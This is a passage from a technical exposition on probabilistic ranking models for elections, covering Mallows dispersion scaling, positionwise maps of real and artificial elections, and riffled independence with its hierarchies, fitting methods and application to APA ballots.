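Take ten alternatives with a normalised dispersion of 0.5, so that φ is 0.65, and increase their number to a hundred. The results for the top alternative of the central order depend on which parameter stays fixed:

| Top alternative | 10 alternatives | 100, same φ | 100, same normalised dispersion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comes first | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Average place | 2.7 | 2.9 | 18.2 |
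| Beats the second alternative | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Beats the bottom alternative | 94% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Keeping φ fixed preserves the favourite's share of first-place votes and its majority over its closest rival, while keeping the normalised dispersion fixed at least roughly preserves how far down the field the favourite tends to finish and how often it beats the weakest alternative.

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy prove that, as m grows, a property of Mallows samples cannot stay sensitive to both φ and the normalised dispersion. Their theorem covers any property that consistently rises or consistently falls as φ rises, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If fixing the normalised dispersion makes the property converge to a limit that depends on the dispersion chosen, then fixing φ makes it converge to the same limit for every φ strictly between 0 and 1. The reverse also holds. This is because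 a fixed φ sends the normalised dispersion to 0 as m grows, and a fixed normalised dispersion sends φ to 1.

The classic and normalised versions differ in how they treat an added alternative. In the classic version, it goes at the bottom of the central order and doesn't change the relations among the others. In the normalised version, it behaves more like an alternative of random quality, and the others move closer together.

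An experiment supports this reading. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy sampled 100 rankings of 200 alternatives, deleted alternatives at random, and counted how many rankings put the plurality winner first among those left. They compared this count with the count in profiles sampled directly at the smaller size. The counts nearly matched for the normalised Mallows model but differed greatly for the classic one.

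### Football, songs and cyclists

Which assumption suits real rankings is an empirical question, and Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy looked for collections in which the number of alternatives varies widely. They used three:

- **American college football.** Media outlets rank the teams every week. Some rank only one division and others rank two, so each week gives a shorter and a longer profile.
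- **Spotify.** Each profile covers one country and one month, with one ranking of the most-streamed songs per day.
- **Tour de France.** Each profile is one year's race, and each stage ranks the cyclists.

A real profile has no known central order, and finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Disagreement was therefore measured with a quicker substitute based on position tables, which is 0 when all the rankings are identical and 1 when every alternative takes every rank equally often. As the number of alternatives grew, this measure stayed about the same in all three collections, whereas the classic Mallows model with a fixed φ predicts that it would fall towards zero.

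In the Spotify data, the estimate of φ is about 0.6 for profiles of 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for profiles of 160. Both values correspond to a normalised dispersion of about 0.10, so the higher φ is not evidence that listeners' tastes fluctuate more when the list is longer. An experimenter who fitted 0.6 to the short lists and used it to generate lists of 160 songs would get a normalised dispersion of 0.04, less than half that of the real lists.

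The evidence is consistent but narrow, because all three collections have something like an underlying order of strength or popularity and none is a political election. In the Spotify profiles, the number of songs is also related to how much the rankings disagree. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy kept only songs that appeared in the chart every day of the month, so months with a fast-changing chart have fewer songs. The football comparison avoids this problem because its short and long profiles come from the same weeks.

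### Experiments that need a second look

They call into question a comparison in the 2014 work by Busa-Fekete and others on finding rankings through paired questions. With ten alternatives and φ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the new algorithm beat a baseline only for the smaller values of φ. With twenty alternatives and the same values, it won more widely, and the paper describes its advantage as "even more pronounced". But φ = 0.7 means a normalised dispersion of 0.56 with ten alternatives and 0.37 with twenty, so the larger advantage may come from the longer lists or from votes that agree more.

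A fixed φ is easier to defend in that setting than in most, because questions about neighbours in the central order, which are the hardest, stay equally hard. But the other pairs still become easier on average, so we can't tell from the experiment which change produced the advantage.

The same caution applies to fitted values. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and finds φ = 0.5 for the first set and 0.9 for the second. The company concludes that opinions vary more about the provocative ones. The normalised dispersions are 0.50 and 0.70, so the conclusion is still correct, but the difference is half as large as the difference in φ. A φ of about 0.82 for the 25 provocative advertisements would have given the same normalised dispersion as for the conventional ones.

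They also name a case where the classic version probably fits better. Websites publish lists of the best ten or twenty smartphones, and a longer list mostly adds phones that are worse than those already on it. Repeated insertion does the same as it continues down the central order.

### Drawing a map of elections

To say whether a Mallows sample resembles a real election, we need to compare profiles with different voters and different candidates. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, do this with position tables. Their positionwise distance takes three steps:

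1. Convert each position table from counts into shares of the voters.
2. Match each candidate in one election with a candidate in the other, and find how far the first candidate's votes must move to reproduce the second candidate's ranks. Moving 10% of the votes by two places costs 0.2.
3. Use the matching with the smallest total cost, which standard algorithms find quickly, and divide that cost by (m² − 1)/3. This puts complete agreement and complete disorder at distance 1 from each other.

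On the APA ballots, for example, Kiesler finished first on 28.0%, in the top two on 44.8%, in the top three on 58.6% and in the top four on 76.9%. If he took every rank equally often, these shares would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The absolute differences add up to 0.173. The total for all five candidates is 0.675, and dividing by 8 gives a distance of 0.084 from complete disorder.

For a map, Szufa and colleagues compute the distance between every two elections in a collection. An algorithm then treats the elections as points joined by springs, each with a natural length equal to the distance it represents, and moves the points until the springs are under as little strain as possible. Four artificial elections serve as landmarks:

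- **Identity:** all voters report the same ranking.
- **Uniformity:** every ranking is equally common.
- **Antagonism:** half the voters report one ranking and half report its reversal.
- **Stratification:** all voters agree which half of the candidates is better, and on nothing else.

Identity and uniformity are the furthest apart. For large m, antagonism is at distance 3/4 from identity and 1/2 from uniformity, and stratification is at distance 1/2 from identity and 3/4 from uniformity.

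A more exact distance matches the voters as well as the candidates and adds up the swap distances between matched ballots, but it takes far too long to compute for large elections. Even a map of elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a computing cluster. On a varied set of 340 elections, the positionwise distance had a correlation of 0.745 with the more exact one, which is good but still allows some large disagreements.

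### Where models and real elections land

On a map of 480 artificial elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, Mallows elections form a path from identity to uniformity, and urn elections form another. Impartial culture covers only a small area next to uniformity, so experiments that use it alone leave most of the map untested. Spatial elections from squares and higher-dimensional cubes lie fairly close together, but those from a line lie apart from them. Spatial elections with points on a circle or a sphere are near impartial culture.

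Szufa and colleagues then placed real elections on a similar map. They took eleven datasets of political elections, sports results and surveys, kept the ten candidates with the best average ranks in each election, and completed unfinished ballots by imitating voters whose ballots began the same way. From each dataset they drew 15 elections of 100 votes.

These 165 elections occupy a small part of the map. Most are closer to uniformity than to identity, and none lies in the region around antagonism. *Map of Elections* (2024), Szufa's doctoral thesis, describes the amount of antagonism as surprisingly small. The Mallows path runs right through the real elections, while urn elections are further away on average. For each type of election, Szufa and colleagues looked for the normalised dispersion whose samples came closest:

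| Type | Best normalised dispersion | Average distance from the samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Political | 0.750 | 0.15 |
| Survey | 0.730 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.534 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.700 | 0.22 |

They recommend values between 0.7 and 0.8 for typical elections, or 0.5 to 0.8 to cover the whole range. For ten candidates, 0.75 corresponds to φ = 0.83, and for a hundred, to about 0.98. A φ of 0.5, which might seem moderate, is far below both.

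Most of the 0.15 distance for political elections is sampling noise, since two samples of 100 votes from the same ten-candidate model are roughly 0.1 apart by chance alone. A single value therefore describes the position tables of these elections quite well. The sports results vary too much for one value to suit them all.

The method also gives results similar to those of ordinary fitting. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (2022) estimated a Mallows model for 165 real elections, once from the position tables and once from the Kemeny ranking. The two central orders differed by an average of 2.81 swaps out of a possible 45.

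*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) concludes that the Mallows model is very good at producing elections like real ones, as measured by this distance, if the experimenter sets the dispersion to suit the type of election and the number of candidates. All its experiments used ten candidates.

### Unfinished ballots change the picture

Keeping ten candidates and completing the ballots alters the very votes that the map is supposed to describe. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, avoid both steps. They describe each election by three numbers:

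- **Agreement** is the average winning margin over all pairs of candidates, as a share of the voters. If the share of voters who leave both members of a pair unranked is larger than the margin, that share counts instead.
- **Diversity** measures how far ballots lie from the nearest of a few representative ballots, averaged over choices of one to five representatives.
- **Polarisation** measures how much closer the ballots come to their nearest representative when there are two representatives instead of one.

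Two equal and opposite camps have an agreement of 0 and a polarisation of 1, because a second representative ballot removes all the remaining distance. The distance between two elections is the straight-line distance between their three numbers, so it works for elections of different sizes.

The resulting map covers much of PrefLib, with elections of 3 to about 2,600 candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues find that most of them fall among three kinds of artificial election, and recommend these ranges for realistic votes:

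- Mallows elections with a normalised dispersion of 0.2 to 0.7.
- Urn elections with α from 0.2 to 0.5, or up to 2 to include profiles with large blocks of identical ballots.
- Spatial elections from cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions.

The Mallows range hardly overlaps with the earlier advice of 0.7 to 0.8. One cause is the treatment of unranked candidates. In one of the sushi surveys, 5,000 people ranked their ten favourites out of 100 kinds. For an average pair of kinds, 81% of respondents left both unranked, which counts as agreement under the new measure. The artificial election closest to this survey has a normalised dispersion of 0.23. However, respondents may not regard the 90 kinds they left out as equally bad. The new range is also meant to cover sports results and music charts, where rankings agree more than in politics.

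Faliszewski and colleagues read the ranges off the horizontal positions of points on a flat map, after leaving out the elections closest to identity, so the ends of the ranges are approximate. They also list the closest artificial election for each real one, and this list is less favourable to Mallows than the earlier map. Of ten APA elections, eight are closest to a three-dimensional spatial election and two to an urn election. All ten elections from New South Wales are closest to urn elections. Mallows does much better where the rankings roughly follow a common order. A Mallows election is the closest match for all ten sets of Spotify charts and eight of ten Formula 1 seasons.

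Part of the new map contains many real elections but no artificial ones from any of the models, so combining the three recommended kinds still leaves out some real elections.

### What closeness on the map leaves open

The positionwise distance can miss factions because position tables treat each candidate separately. The APA ballots are only 0.084 from uniformity, despite the split between academics and clinicians. An experiment on how a rule treats factions would give misleading results if it replaced these ballots with a nearby sample from impartial culture, which has no factions.

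Positionwise distance can also fail to reflect majority cycles. A profile divided equally among A B C, B C A and C A B is at distance zero from uniformity, yet it contains a cycle with majorities of two to one, while under uniformity every pair is tied. Since many voting rules differ mainly in how they handle cycles, closeness on this map is weak evidence that the rules would behave alike in two elections. The newer distance separates these two profiles, but it reduces each election to three numbers, so it cannot distinguish every pair of differing profiles.

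Flattening the distances into a picture adds further errors. On the map of 480 elections, the distances in the picture correlate at 0.98 with the original ones, so the overall layout is reliable, but the distance between an individual pair can still be misleading. *Map of Elections* reports one small map in which the distance between two points is wrong by almost a factor of 8. For a particular pair, the computed distance is more reliable than the picture.

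Some properties hardly depend on an election's position. Dodgson's rule picks the candidate who needs the fewest swaps in the ballots to beat every rival head to head. Szufa and colleagues found that computing the Dodgson winner took about the same time for nearly every model, wherever the model's elections lay. The main exception, which took far longer, was an artificial model in which voters take the candidates in a fixed order and put each one in the highest or lowest place still free.

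### Choosing test data

The right source of votes depends on what the experiment is for. Variety matters more than realism for finding an algorithm's worst cases. For example, an experiment restricted to realistic votes would have missed the elections on which Dodgson's rule was slow to compute, because nobody expects real voters to behave like the model that generated them.

Estimates of how often something happens in practice are better if they start from real elections of the relevant kind and use models that generate similar ones. When the kind is unknown, Boehmer and colleagues suggest models that lie between identity, uniformity and the spatial elections of two or more dimensions, such as Mallows, urns with low contagion and five-dimensional cubes. Using several models is safer than searching for the best, because their errors differ. A Mallows sample has no factions and an urn sample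 has too many identical ballots, so a result that holds for both is less likely to come from either defect. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) takes this approach, using normalised Mallows, urn and spatial elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters.

An experimenter who varies the number of alternatives has to decide what the extra ones are like. Normalised dispersion is the better default for candidates of mixed quality, and a fixed φ suits lists that grow by adding weaker entries. Running both takes little extra work, since only the conversion to φ differs. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) tests its rules on both versions, using a public software package for sampling votes. Reporting φ with the number of alternatives lets readers convert between the two scales.

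Simulations sometimes need to add a feature of real elections to a standard model. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA--Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) simulates elections between parties, where voters should tend to rank candidates from the same party near each other. It places each party's candidates next to each other in the central order before sampling from the Mallows model. This keeps party colleagues close together on average, but it also gives every voter the same underlying order of parties. A mixture with a different central order for each camp better suits an electorate with rival camps. Normalising the dispersion also matters in such a mixture, because at a fixed φ the camps become more sharply separated as the number of candidates grows.

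## How does riffled independence break a ranking distribution into parts?

The Mallows and Plackett–Luce models replace the list of m! probabilities with a formula. Riffled independence keeps lists of probabilities but makes them much shorter by assuming that certain features of a ranking are independent. Huang and Guestrin introduced it in *Riffled Independence for Ranked Data*. The name comes from the riffle shuffle, in which a dealer cuts a deck into two piles and interleaves them without changing the order of the cards within each pile.

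Ordinary independence between the ranks of two groups of candidates is no use for votes because it forces each group into a fixed set of ranks. Otherwise, candidates from both groups would sometimes get the same rank.

The conflict is only about which ranks each group gets. The order within a group doesn't add to it, because a voter can put peas above corn or corn above peas regardless of how they rank the fruits. Riffled independence therefore describes the order within each group separately from the ranks the group occupies.

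### Two orders and an interleaving

Huang and Guestrin's example has two vegetables (corn and peas) and four fruits (lemon, orange, fig and grapes). Suppose a voter ranks them peas, lemon, fig, grapes, corn, orange. This ranking has three parts, with V for a vegetable and F for a fruit:

| Part | In this ranking | Possibilities | Free parameters |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Relative ranking of the vegetables | Peas, corn | 2 | 1 |
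| Relative ranking of the fruits | Lemon, fig, grapes, orange | 24 | 23 |
| Interleaving | V F F F V F | 15 | 14 |

The vegetables can take any two of the six ranks, so there are 15 interleavings. The three parts determine the ranking, since filling the V places with the vegetables in order and the F places with the fruits in order recovers it. The three parts can be combined in 2 × 24 × 15 = 720 ways, one for each ranking of six foods.

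Two groups A and B are riffle independent if the three parts are mutually independent, so that

P(r) = P(interleaving) × P(relative ranking of A) × P(relative ranking of B).

Suppose 70% of voters prefer peas to corn, 10% order the fruits as above, and 20% have the interleaving V F F F V F. The ranking in the table then has probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014. The model has 1 + 23 + 14 = 38 free parameters, compared with 719 for the saturated model. For ten alternatives in two groups of five, it has 489 instead of 3,628,799.

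Once the groups are known, fitting the model only requires counting. The maximum likelihood estimate of each part's probability is the share of voters whose ballots contain that part. A ranking that nobody cast still gets a positive probability if each of its three parts appears on some ballot. The most probable ranking is just as easy to find, because it combines the most probable interleaving with the most probable order of each group.

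Under riffled independence, voters who prefer peas to corn can't be keener on vegetables in general than voters who prefer corn. The assumption still allows half the voters to rank both vegetables at the top and the other half to rank both at the bottom, which a single Mallows or Plackett–Luce model cannot describe.

Voter camps that also disagree about the order within each group are harder to model. If half the voters report A B C D and half report D C B A, the order within any pair of alternatives determines the order within the other pair, so no split into pairs is riffle independent. Splitting off one alternative works better, but even the best such model gives half its probability to rankings that no voter reported. If that alternative is A, these rankings are A D C B and B C D A.

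Ordinary independence is the special case in which a single interleaving has probability one. Under impartial culture, every group is riffle independent of the rest.

### Biased shuffles

The number of interleavings grows quickly, so Huang and Guestrin also propose a family with a single parameter, α, which they call biased riffle shuffles. The procedure fills the ranks from the bottom, like a dealer dropping cards. If p members of A and q members of B remain, the next place up goes to A with probability

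αp / (αp + (1 − α)q),

and otherwise to B. With α = 0.5, all interleavings are equally likely. With α = 0, A always takes the top ranks, and with α = 1 it always takes the bottom ones.

Let A be the two vegetables and α = 0.25. A fruit takes last place with probability 3/3.5 = 6/7. Filling the remaining places from the bottom up gives the interleaving V V F F F F a probability of 6/7 × 9/11 × 3/4 × 3/5, or 32%, and F F F F V V a probability of 1.1%, compared with 6.7% each if all interleavings were equally likely. A Plackett–Luce model that chooses the worst remaining food first gives the same probabilities as the riffle if every fruit has three times the weight of every vegetable.

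A biased shuffle reduces the number of parameters in the food example from 38 to 25, but it gives the whole electorate the same leaning, so it can't make V V F F F F and F F F F V V both common. A mixture of two shuffles with different values of α can, but it needs two more parameters. Another extension lets α depend on how many cards have already fallen from each pile.

### Hierarchies and thin chains

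Most of the 38 parameters describe the order of the fruits. That order is itself a ranking, so we can split it again, for example into citrus fruits (lemon and orange) and Mediterranean fruits (fig and grapes). To produce a ranking, the model works from the smallest groups upwards:

1. Order the citrus fruits and the Mediterranean fruits separately, for example lemon, orange and grapes, fig.
2. Interleave them to get grapes, lemon, orange, fig.
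3. Order the vegetables, for example peas, corn.
4. Interleave the vegetables with the fruits to get peas, grapes, lemon, orange, fig, corn.

Each pair needs one parameter, the interleaving of the fruits needs 5, and the top interleaving needs 14, which makes 22.

The order of the splits affects which distributions a hierarchy can describe. A hierarchy that first joins the vegetables with the citrus fruits also has 22 parameters, but it describes a different family of distributions. Huang and Guestrin show that both families are contained in a wider one, in which the orders within the three pairs are independent of each other and of the pattern that sets which ranks each pair occupies. There are 90 such patterns, whose probabilities take 89 parameters, and the order within each pair takes one more, so the wider family has 92 parameters.

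*Efficient Probabilistic Inference with Partial Ranking Queries* (2012) compares these hierarchies to Bayesian networks, which link each variable only to those it directly depends on. Both use independence assumptions to replace one huge table with several smaller ones. For the five APA candidates, a hierarchy could split off Iscoe, the community psychologist, and then separate the two researchers from the two clinicians. Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2012), in *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings*, count 11 free parameters for this hierarchy, compared with 119 for the saturated model.

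Even a hierarchy can have too many parameters, because two groups of 20 alternatives can be interleaved in about 138 billion ways. Thin chains avoid this by splitting off only a small number k of alternatives at a time. With ten alternatives, a chain that removes them one by one has 45 parameters, and a chain that removes them in pairs has 95. For a fixed k, the number of parameters grows in proportion to m^(k+1), where m is the number of alternatives. Huang and colleagues give the power as k, which is one too low, since a chain with k = 1 has m(m − 1)/2 parameters, which grows as m².

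### Which classical models have this property?

The Mallows model is riffle independent for any split of its central order into a top block and a bottom block. To prove this, call the blocks A and B and sort the pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order into three counts:

- Pairs within A depend only on the relative ranking of A.
- Pairs within B depend only on the relative ranking of B.
- Pairs with one member in each block depend only on the interleaving, because such a pair is wrong exactly when the member of B is above the member of A.

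The swap distance is the sum of the three counts, so φ^distance is a product of three factors, one for each part of the ranking, as the definition of riffled independence requires.

The argument fails if the group is not a block at one end of the central order. Take the central order A B C with φ = 0.5, remove one alternative, and ask how often the other two appear in their central order:

| Alternative removed | When it is first | When it is second | When it is last |
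|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The rank of A or C is independent of the order of the other two items, but the order of A and C depends on the rank of B. When B is second, the only possible rankings are A B C and C B A. The second ranking not only reverses A and C but also puts B on the wrong side of both, so the number of wrong pairs between B and the other two items depends on the order of A and C.

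Each block of a Mallows model follows a Mallows model with the same φ, so it can be split again by the same argument. A Mallows model therefore fits every hierarchy that keeps the central order from left to right. One such hierarchy is a chain that removes the alternatives one by one from the top, and Huang and colleagues credit the result for this chain to Huang (2011), *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning on Permutations*. Meek and Meilă's tree model is also a riffle independent hierarchy, but a single φ at each branching point sets the probabilities of all the interleavings there, whereas a general hierarchy allows any probabilities.

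A thin chain, which removes one alternative at a time, is equivalent to the general insertion model of Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter. When a group has only one member, its relative ranking is trivial and the interleaving is that member's rank. Riffled independence then means that this rank is independent of the order of all the other alternatives. The same assumption is applied to the alternatives that remain after each removal. Rebuilding the ranking by inserting the alternatives in reverse order of removal gives the repeated insertion model with free insertion probabilities.

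Generalised Mallows by alternative is a special case of the insertion model, so it is also a thin chain, but generalised Mallows by rank is not a thin chain. Suppose φ is 0.5 for the first choice among A, B and C, and 1 for the second. If A comes first, voters order B and C at random, but if A comes last, two thirds of them put B above C, so A cannot be split off. Splitting off B or C fails too. The version by rank describes voters who agree about the top places but not about the rest, and riffled independence can only approximate it.

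Plackett–Luce usually lacks the property as well. Suppose the weights are 1 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. If a comes first, the odds of b over c are 2. If a is in the middle, they are 3. If a comes last, b c a has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 and c b a has probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, so the odds are 1.5. Learning that a came last shifts the odds toward c because b usually beats a anyway, while c does so only half the time.

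The same comparison works for groups of any size. Let b and c be the two lowest-ranked members of their group, and let W be the total weight of the other group. If the other group takes the top ranks, the odds of b over c are w_b : w_c. If it takes the bottom ranks, they are (w_b + W) : (w_c + W). These odds are equal only if b and c have equal weights, so a Plackett–Luce model is riffle independent for a split only if all members of each group have the same weight. In that case every order within a group is equally likely, and the model describes only how the two groups interleave.

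Plackett–Luce does have the stagewise property described earlier, which is that once we know which alternatives are above a given rank, their order is independent of the order of those below. Riffled independence instead concerns groups of alternatives chosen in advance, whatever ranks they take. A model can have one property without the other.

### Finding the groups

The groups are often unknown. In *Learning Hierarchical Riffle Independent Groupings from Rankings*, Huang and Guestrin gave the first automated method for finding them from votes. The natural criterion for choosing a split is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best riffle independent model from the votes, because the split that minimizes it has the highest likelihood. In the Plackett–Luce example, splitting off a gives a divergence of only 0.0095, so a model can violate riffled independence and still come very close to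 it. Splitting off B in the Mallows example gives 0.036.

This criterion is impractical with many alternatives. Fourteen candidates can be split into two groups in 8,191 ways, and thirty in more than 500 million. Each split also requires estimating every part again, and a group of seven has 5,040 possible orders, about twice the number of complete ballots from Meath.

Huang and Guestrin therefore use a score based on mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when they are independent. The score of a split is

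I(ranks of A; relative ranking of B) + I(ranks of B; relative ranking of A).

This sum is zero exactly when A and B are riffle independent. If they are, A's relative ranking and the interleaving are together independent of B's relative ranking. The ranks of A depend only on those two parts, so the first term is zero. The second is zero by the same argument with A and B swapped. Conversely, the ranks of A reveal both A's relative ranking and the interleaving. If the first term is zero, these two together are independent of B's relative ranking. If the second term is also zero, A's relative ranking is independent of the interleaving, so all three parts are mutually independent.

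Comparing only the two relative rankings would not be enough to establish riffled independence. Suppose voters order A and B at random and C and D at random, but put A and B in the top two places if they prefer A to B, and in the bottom two otherwise. The relative rankings of the two pairs are independent, but the order of A and B determines how the pairs are interleaved.

Estimating the full score would again take too many votes, so the method breaks it into small pieces. For an alternative i in one group and a pair j and k in the other, it estimates

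I(rank of i; whether j is above k)

and adds the results over all such triples. With 14 candidates there are 1,092 of these quantities, each of which needs only a table with 14 rows and 2 columns. If the fruits and vegetables are riffle independent, for instance, the rank of corn reveals nothing about whether grapes are above figs.

A total of zero is necessary for riffled independence but not sufficient. Consider two groups of three, A B C and D E F. Call the orders A B C, B C A and C A B even and the other three odd, and do the same for D E F. Suppose each voter's two orders are either both even or both odd, and are otherwise random. The complete order of one group then rules out half the orders of the other, but the rank of a single alternative reveals nothing about the other group's order, because each alternative takes each place equally often in even and odd orders. Huang and Guestrin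 expect the shortcut to work in most practical cases, and it is hard to see why voters would behave as in this example.

They also prove that the method finds the correct split with high probability if every triple within each group has mutual information above some ε and the number of votes is on the order of m⁴/ε², ignoring logarithms. The mutual information condition is strong, and Mallows votes do not meet it, because the rank of the top alternative in any block is independent of the order of the others. Mallows votes also have no unique correct split, since every cut of the central order is equally good.

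The sum over triples favours very uneven splits because fewer triples cross between the groups. With ten alternatives, 36 triples cross if one group has a single member, compared with 100 if both have five. One remedy is to compare only splits with the same group sizes. Another is to divide the information in the crossing triples by a total that also includes the triples within each group, so that a group scores well only if its own members are strongly related.

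If the smaller group has a known size k, a program can try every set of k alternatives, which is feasible when k is small. For larger groups, Huang and Guestrin use a faster search with two reference alternatives, or anchors:

1. Pick any alternative a, and suppose that another alternative b is in the same group.
2. For every other alternative, estimate how much its rank reveals about whether a is above b. Those whose ranks reveal the least go into the opposite group.
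3. Repeat this with each possible b, score all the resulting splits, and keep the best.

The search does not have to list subsets, and it spends most of its time estimating the triples, which takes a number of steps proportional to nm³. It is less robust than trying every subset because it works best when some pair in the group is strongly related to all the other members. It can miss groups held together by indirect links.

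The program builds a hierarchy by splitting the alternatives into two groups, then splitting each group the same way until the groups are small. It never revises an earlier split, so a mistake near the top affects everything below. In tests on artificial votes from thin chains, which split off four of the 16 alternatives at a time, finding the correct small groups took far fewer votes than finding the whole chain in the right order. The gap was much smaller for balanced hierarchies, which have fewer levels at which the search can go wrong. A practical check is to resample the votes, repeat the search on each sample, and see which groups recur.

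### Convenient questions

Many probabilities can be computed from the parts without summing m! terms. Suppose 70% of voters prefer peas to corn and all 15 interleavings are equally likely. The higher-ranked vegetable is in rank 5 in one interleaving and the lower-ranked one is in rank 5 in four, so peas are in rank 5 with probability 0.7 × 1/15 + 0.3 × 4/15, or 12.7%. Huang and Guestrin extend this to tables for pairs and larger sets of alternatives with a Fourier transform for functions of permutations. The transform's low-frequency terms contain the same information as the position table and the tables for small sets, and it turns a shuffle into matrix multiplication. They prove that tables of a given order for the parts determine the tables of that order for the whole, and they ran the calculation with up to 40 alternatives.

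Riffled independence can also simplify updating the model when we learn part of someone's ranking. "Corn is first" means that corn is the first vegetable and that a vegetable is in first place. We remove the vegetable orders that contradict the first fact and the interleavings that contradict the second, then rescale the rest, and riffled independence still holds. "Corn is third" can't be split this way, because corn's place among the vegetables depends on the interleaving. If the interleaving starts V F V, corn must be the second vegetable, but if it starts F F V, corn must be the first.

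Huang and colleagues prove that the observations that separate under every hierarchy are exactly those that sort the alternatives into tiers, such as a voter's top few choices, approval ballots and star ratings. Updating the model on one of these observations takes a number of steps at most proportional to m times the number of parameters. A comparison such as "corn is above figs" is harder to handle, although a comparison within one of the smallest groups changes only that group's order. Fourier methods, by contrast, work well for "corn is third" but poorly for a long list of top choices. The result about tiers also explains why the Mallows model has a short formula for tiered ballots, since that model is a chain of riffle independent splits.

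The same update makes it possible to learn from unfinished ballots. Expectation maximisation uses the current hierarchy to estimate a distribution over the ways each voter might have completed the ballot, draws complete rankings from it, and searches for groups again. This assumes that the number of alternatives a voter ranks is independent of the voter's preferences. Huang and colleagues doubt that this always holds and suggest that Irish voters who put Sinn Féin first may be more likely to stop there.

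### A wider account of independence

In *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings*, Pérez (2026) derives both riffled independence and repeated insertion from ordinary conditional independence, in which two variables are independent once a third is known. Pérez first replaces the ranks with variables whose values cannot conflict.

These variables are relative ranks. An alternative's relative rank is its position when ranked with a chosen reference set. If A's reference set includes B and B's includes A, they form a loop, and their relative ranks can conflict because A and B cannot both be ahead. Pérez proves that every combination of relative ranks is possible if and only if the references contain no loops of any length. Without loops, relative ranks behave like ordinary variables, and standard methods for Bayesian networks apply to them.

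Suppose the alternatives have a fixed order and the reference set of each one contains all those before it. The relative ranks are then the places at which repeated insertion puts the alternatives, so together they identify the ranking. The network specifies which earlier insertions can affect a later one. With no links, it is the general insertion model, and with every possible link, it is the saturated model. If v has a reference set of size s_v, the number of free parameters is

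Σ s_v × (product of s_u + 1 over all u with a link to v).

With ten alternatives, the model has 45 free parameters if no insertions are linked, 285 if each insertion depends only on the one just before it, and 3,628,799 if all are linked. Lu and Boutilier had already let insertions depend on earlier ones, and a network systematically limits that dependence.

Riffled independence corresponds to two networks holding at once. One inserts all of A and then all of B, the other inserts B first, and both have links only within the groups. In the first network, the insertions of A give its relative ranking and the insertions of B give B's actual ranks, so the missing links between the groups mean that these two are independent. In the second, B's relative ranking is independent of A's actual ranks. Huang and Guestrin's score checks these same two conditions. In the food example, the network that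 starts with the vegetables has 360 free parameters and the one that starts with the fruits has 52, but only 38 remain when both must hold.

Smaller reference sets give coarser models. If we compare B only with A, and C only with B, the six rankings of three alternatives fall into four classes. A B C and C B A each form their own class, A C B and C A B form a third, and B A C and B C A form the fourth. The model assigns a probability to each class, and a further rule has to divide it among the rankings in that class, for example equally.

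Pérez's paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. Learning the links from votes is a standard problem once the reference sets are fixed, but how to choose those sets is still an open problem. Likelihood alone isn't a sufficient criterion, because a model with no references puts every ranking into a single class with probability 1, so it fits any set of votes perfectly while providing no information about them.

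## Does riffled independence describe real votes better?

Huang and Guestrin tried riffled independence on the APA, sushi and Meath rankings. The APA ballots give the clearest test because there are 5,738 of them and only 120 possible rankings, so we can compare a model with the whole distribution of votes. For scale, impartial culture has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.150 from these votes, and a model that makes Kiesler's rank fully independent of the others' ranks has an infinite divergence.

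The best single split separates Iscoe, the community psychologist, from the other four candidates, with a divergence of 0.0398, compared with 0.0841 for splitting off Kiesler. Both models have 27 free parameters, so the difference comes from which candidate is split off. Iscoe's rank is only weakly related to how a voter orders the other four, much more weakly than Kiesler's. For example, a voter who puts Kiesler first probably prefers Bevan, the other research psychologist, to Siegle. This is the strongest link in the data between one candidate's rank and the order of two others.

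Riffled independence is only approximate even for Iscoe. If it held exactly, chance would produce a divergence of about 0.008 with this many ballots, a fifth of the observed divergence. Huang and Guestrin rarely expect it to hold exactly, and treat it as a simplification that lets a model learn from few votes.

### Two camps of psychologists

Diaconis had conjectured that APA members first chose between the academics and the clinicians and then chose within that group. To check this, Huang and Guestrin set Iscoe aside and used only the ballots to search for the best split of the other four candidates. The search put Bevan and Kiesler on one side and Siegle and Wright on the other. The resulting hierarchy has 11 free parameters and a divergence of 0.0676.

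Most of riffled independence's advantage over impartial culture comes from how the two pairs interleave. Both researchers rank above both clinicians on 27.6% of ballots and below both on 21.7%. Each of the other four patterns appears on 12% to 14% of ballots. Impartial culture predicts 16.7% for each of the six.

A single biased riffle shuffle can favor only one group, so Huang and Guestrin fitted a mixture of two, with α at 0.17 and 0.67. The first puts both researchers on top 59% of the time, and the second puts both clinicians on top 34% of the time. A mixture of about 40% of the first and 60% of the second puts both researchers on top 27% of the time and both clinicians on top 21% of the time, close to the shares in the real votes.

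The hierarchy is also stable. Huang and Guestrin drew smaller samples from the ballots and repeated the search on each. With fewer than 100 ballots, about a quarter of the searches returned exactly this hierarchy, one of 105 possible (the paper says 120). With 1,000 ballots, nearly all did.

### Why one Mallows model cannot fit Kiesler

Kiesler's column in the position table is U-shaped because many voters ranked him first and many ranked him last. The table below compares it, in percentages, with the columns of a Mallows model with five alternatives and φ = 0.5.

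| Rank | 1st in central order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Kiesler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
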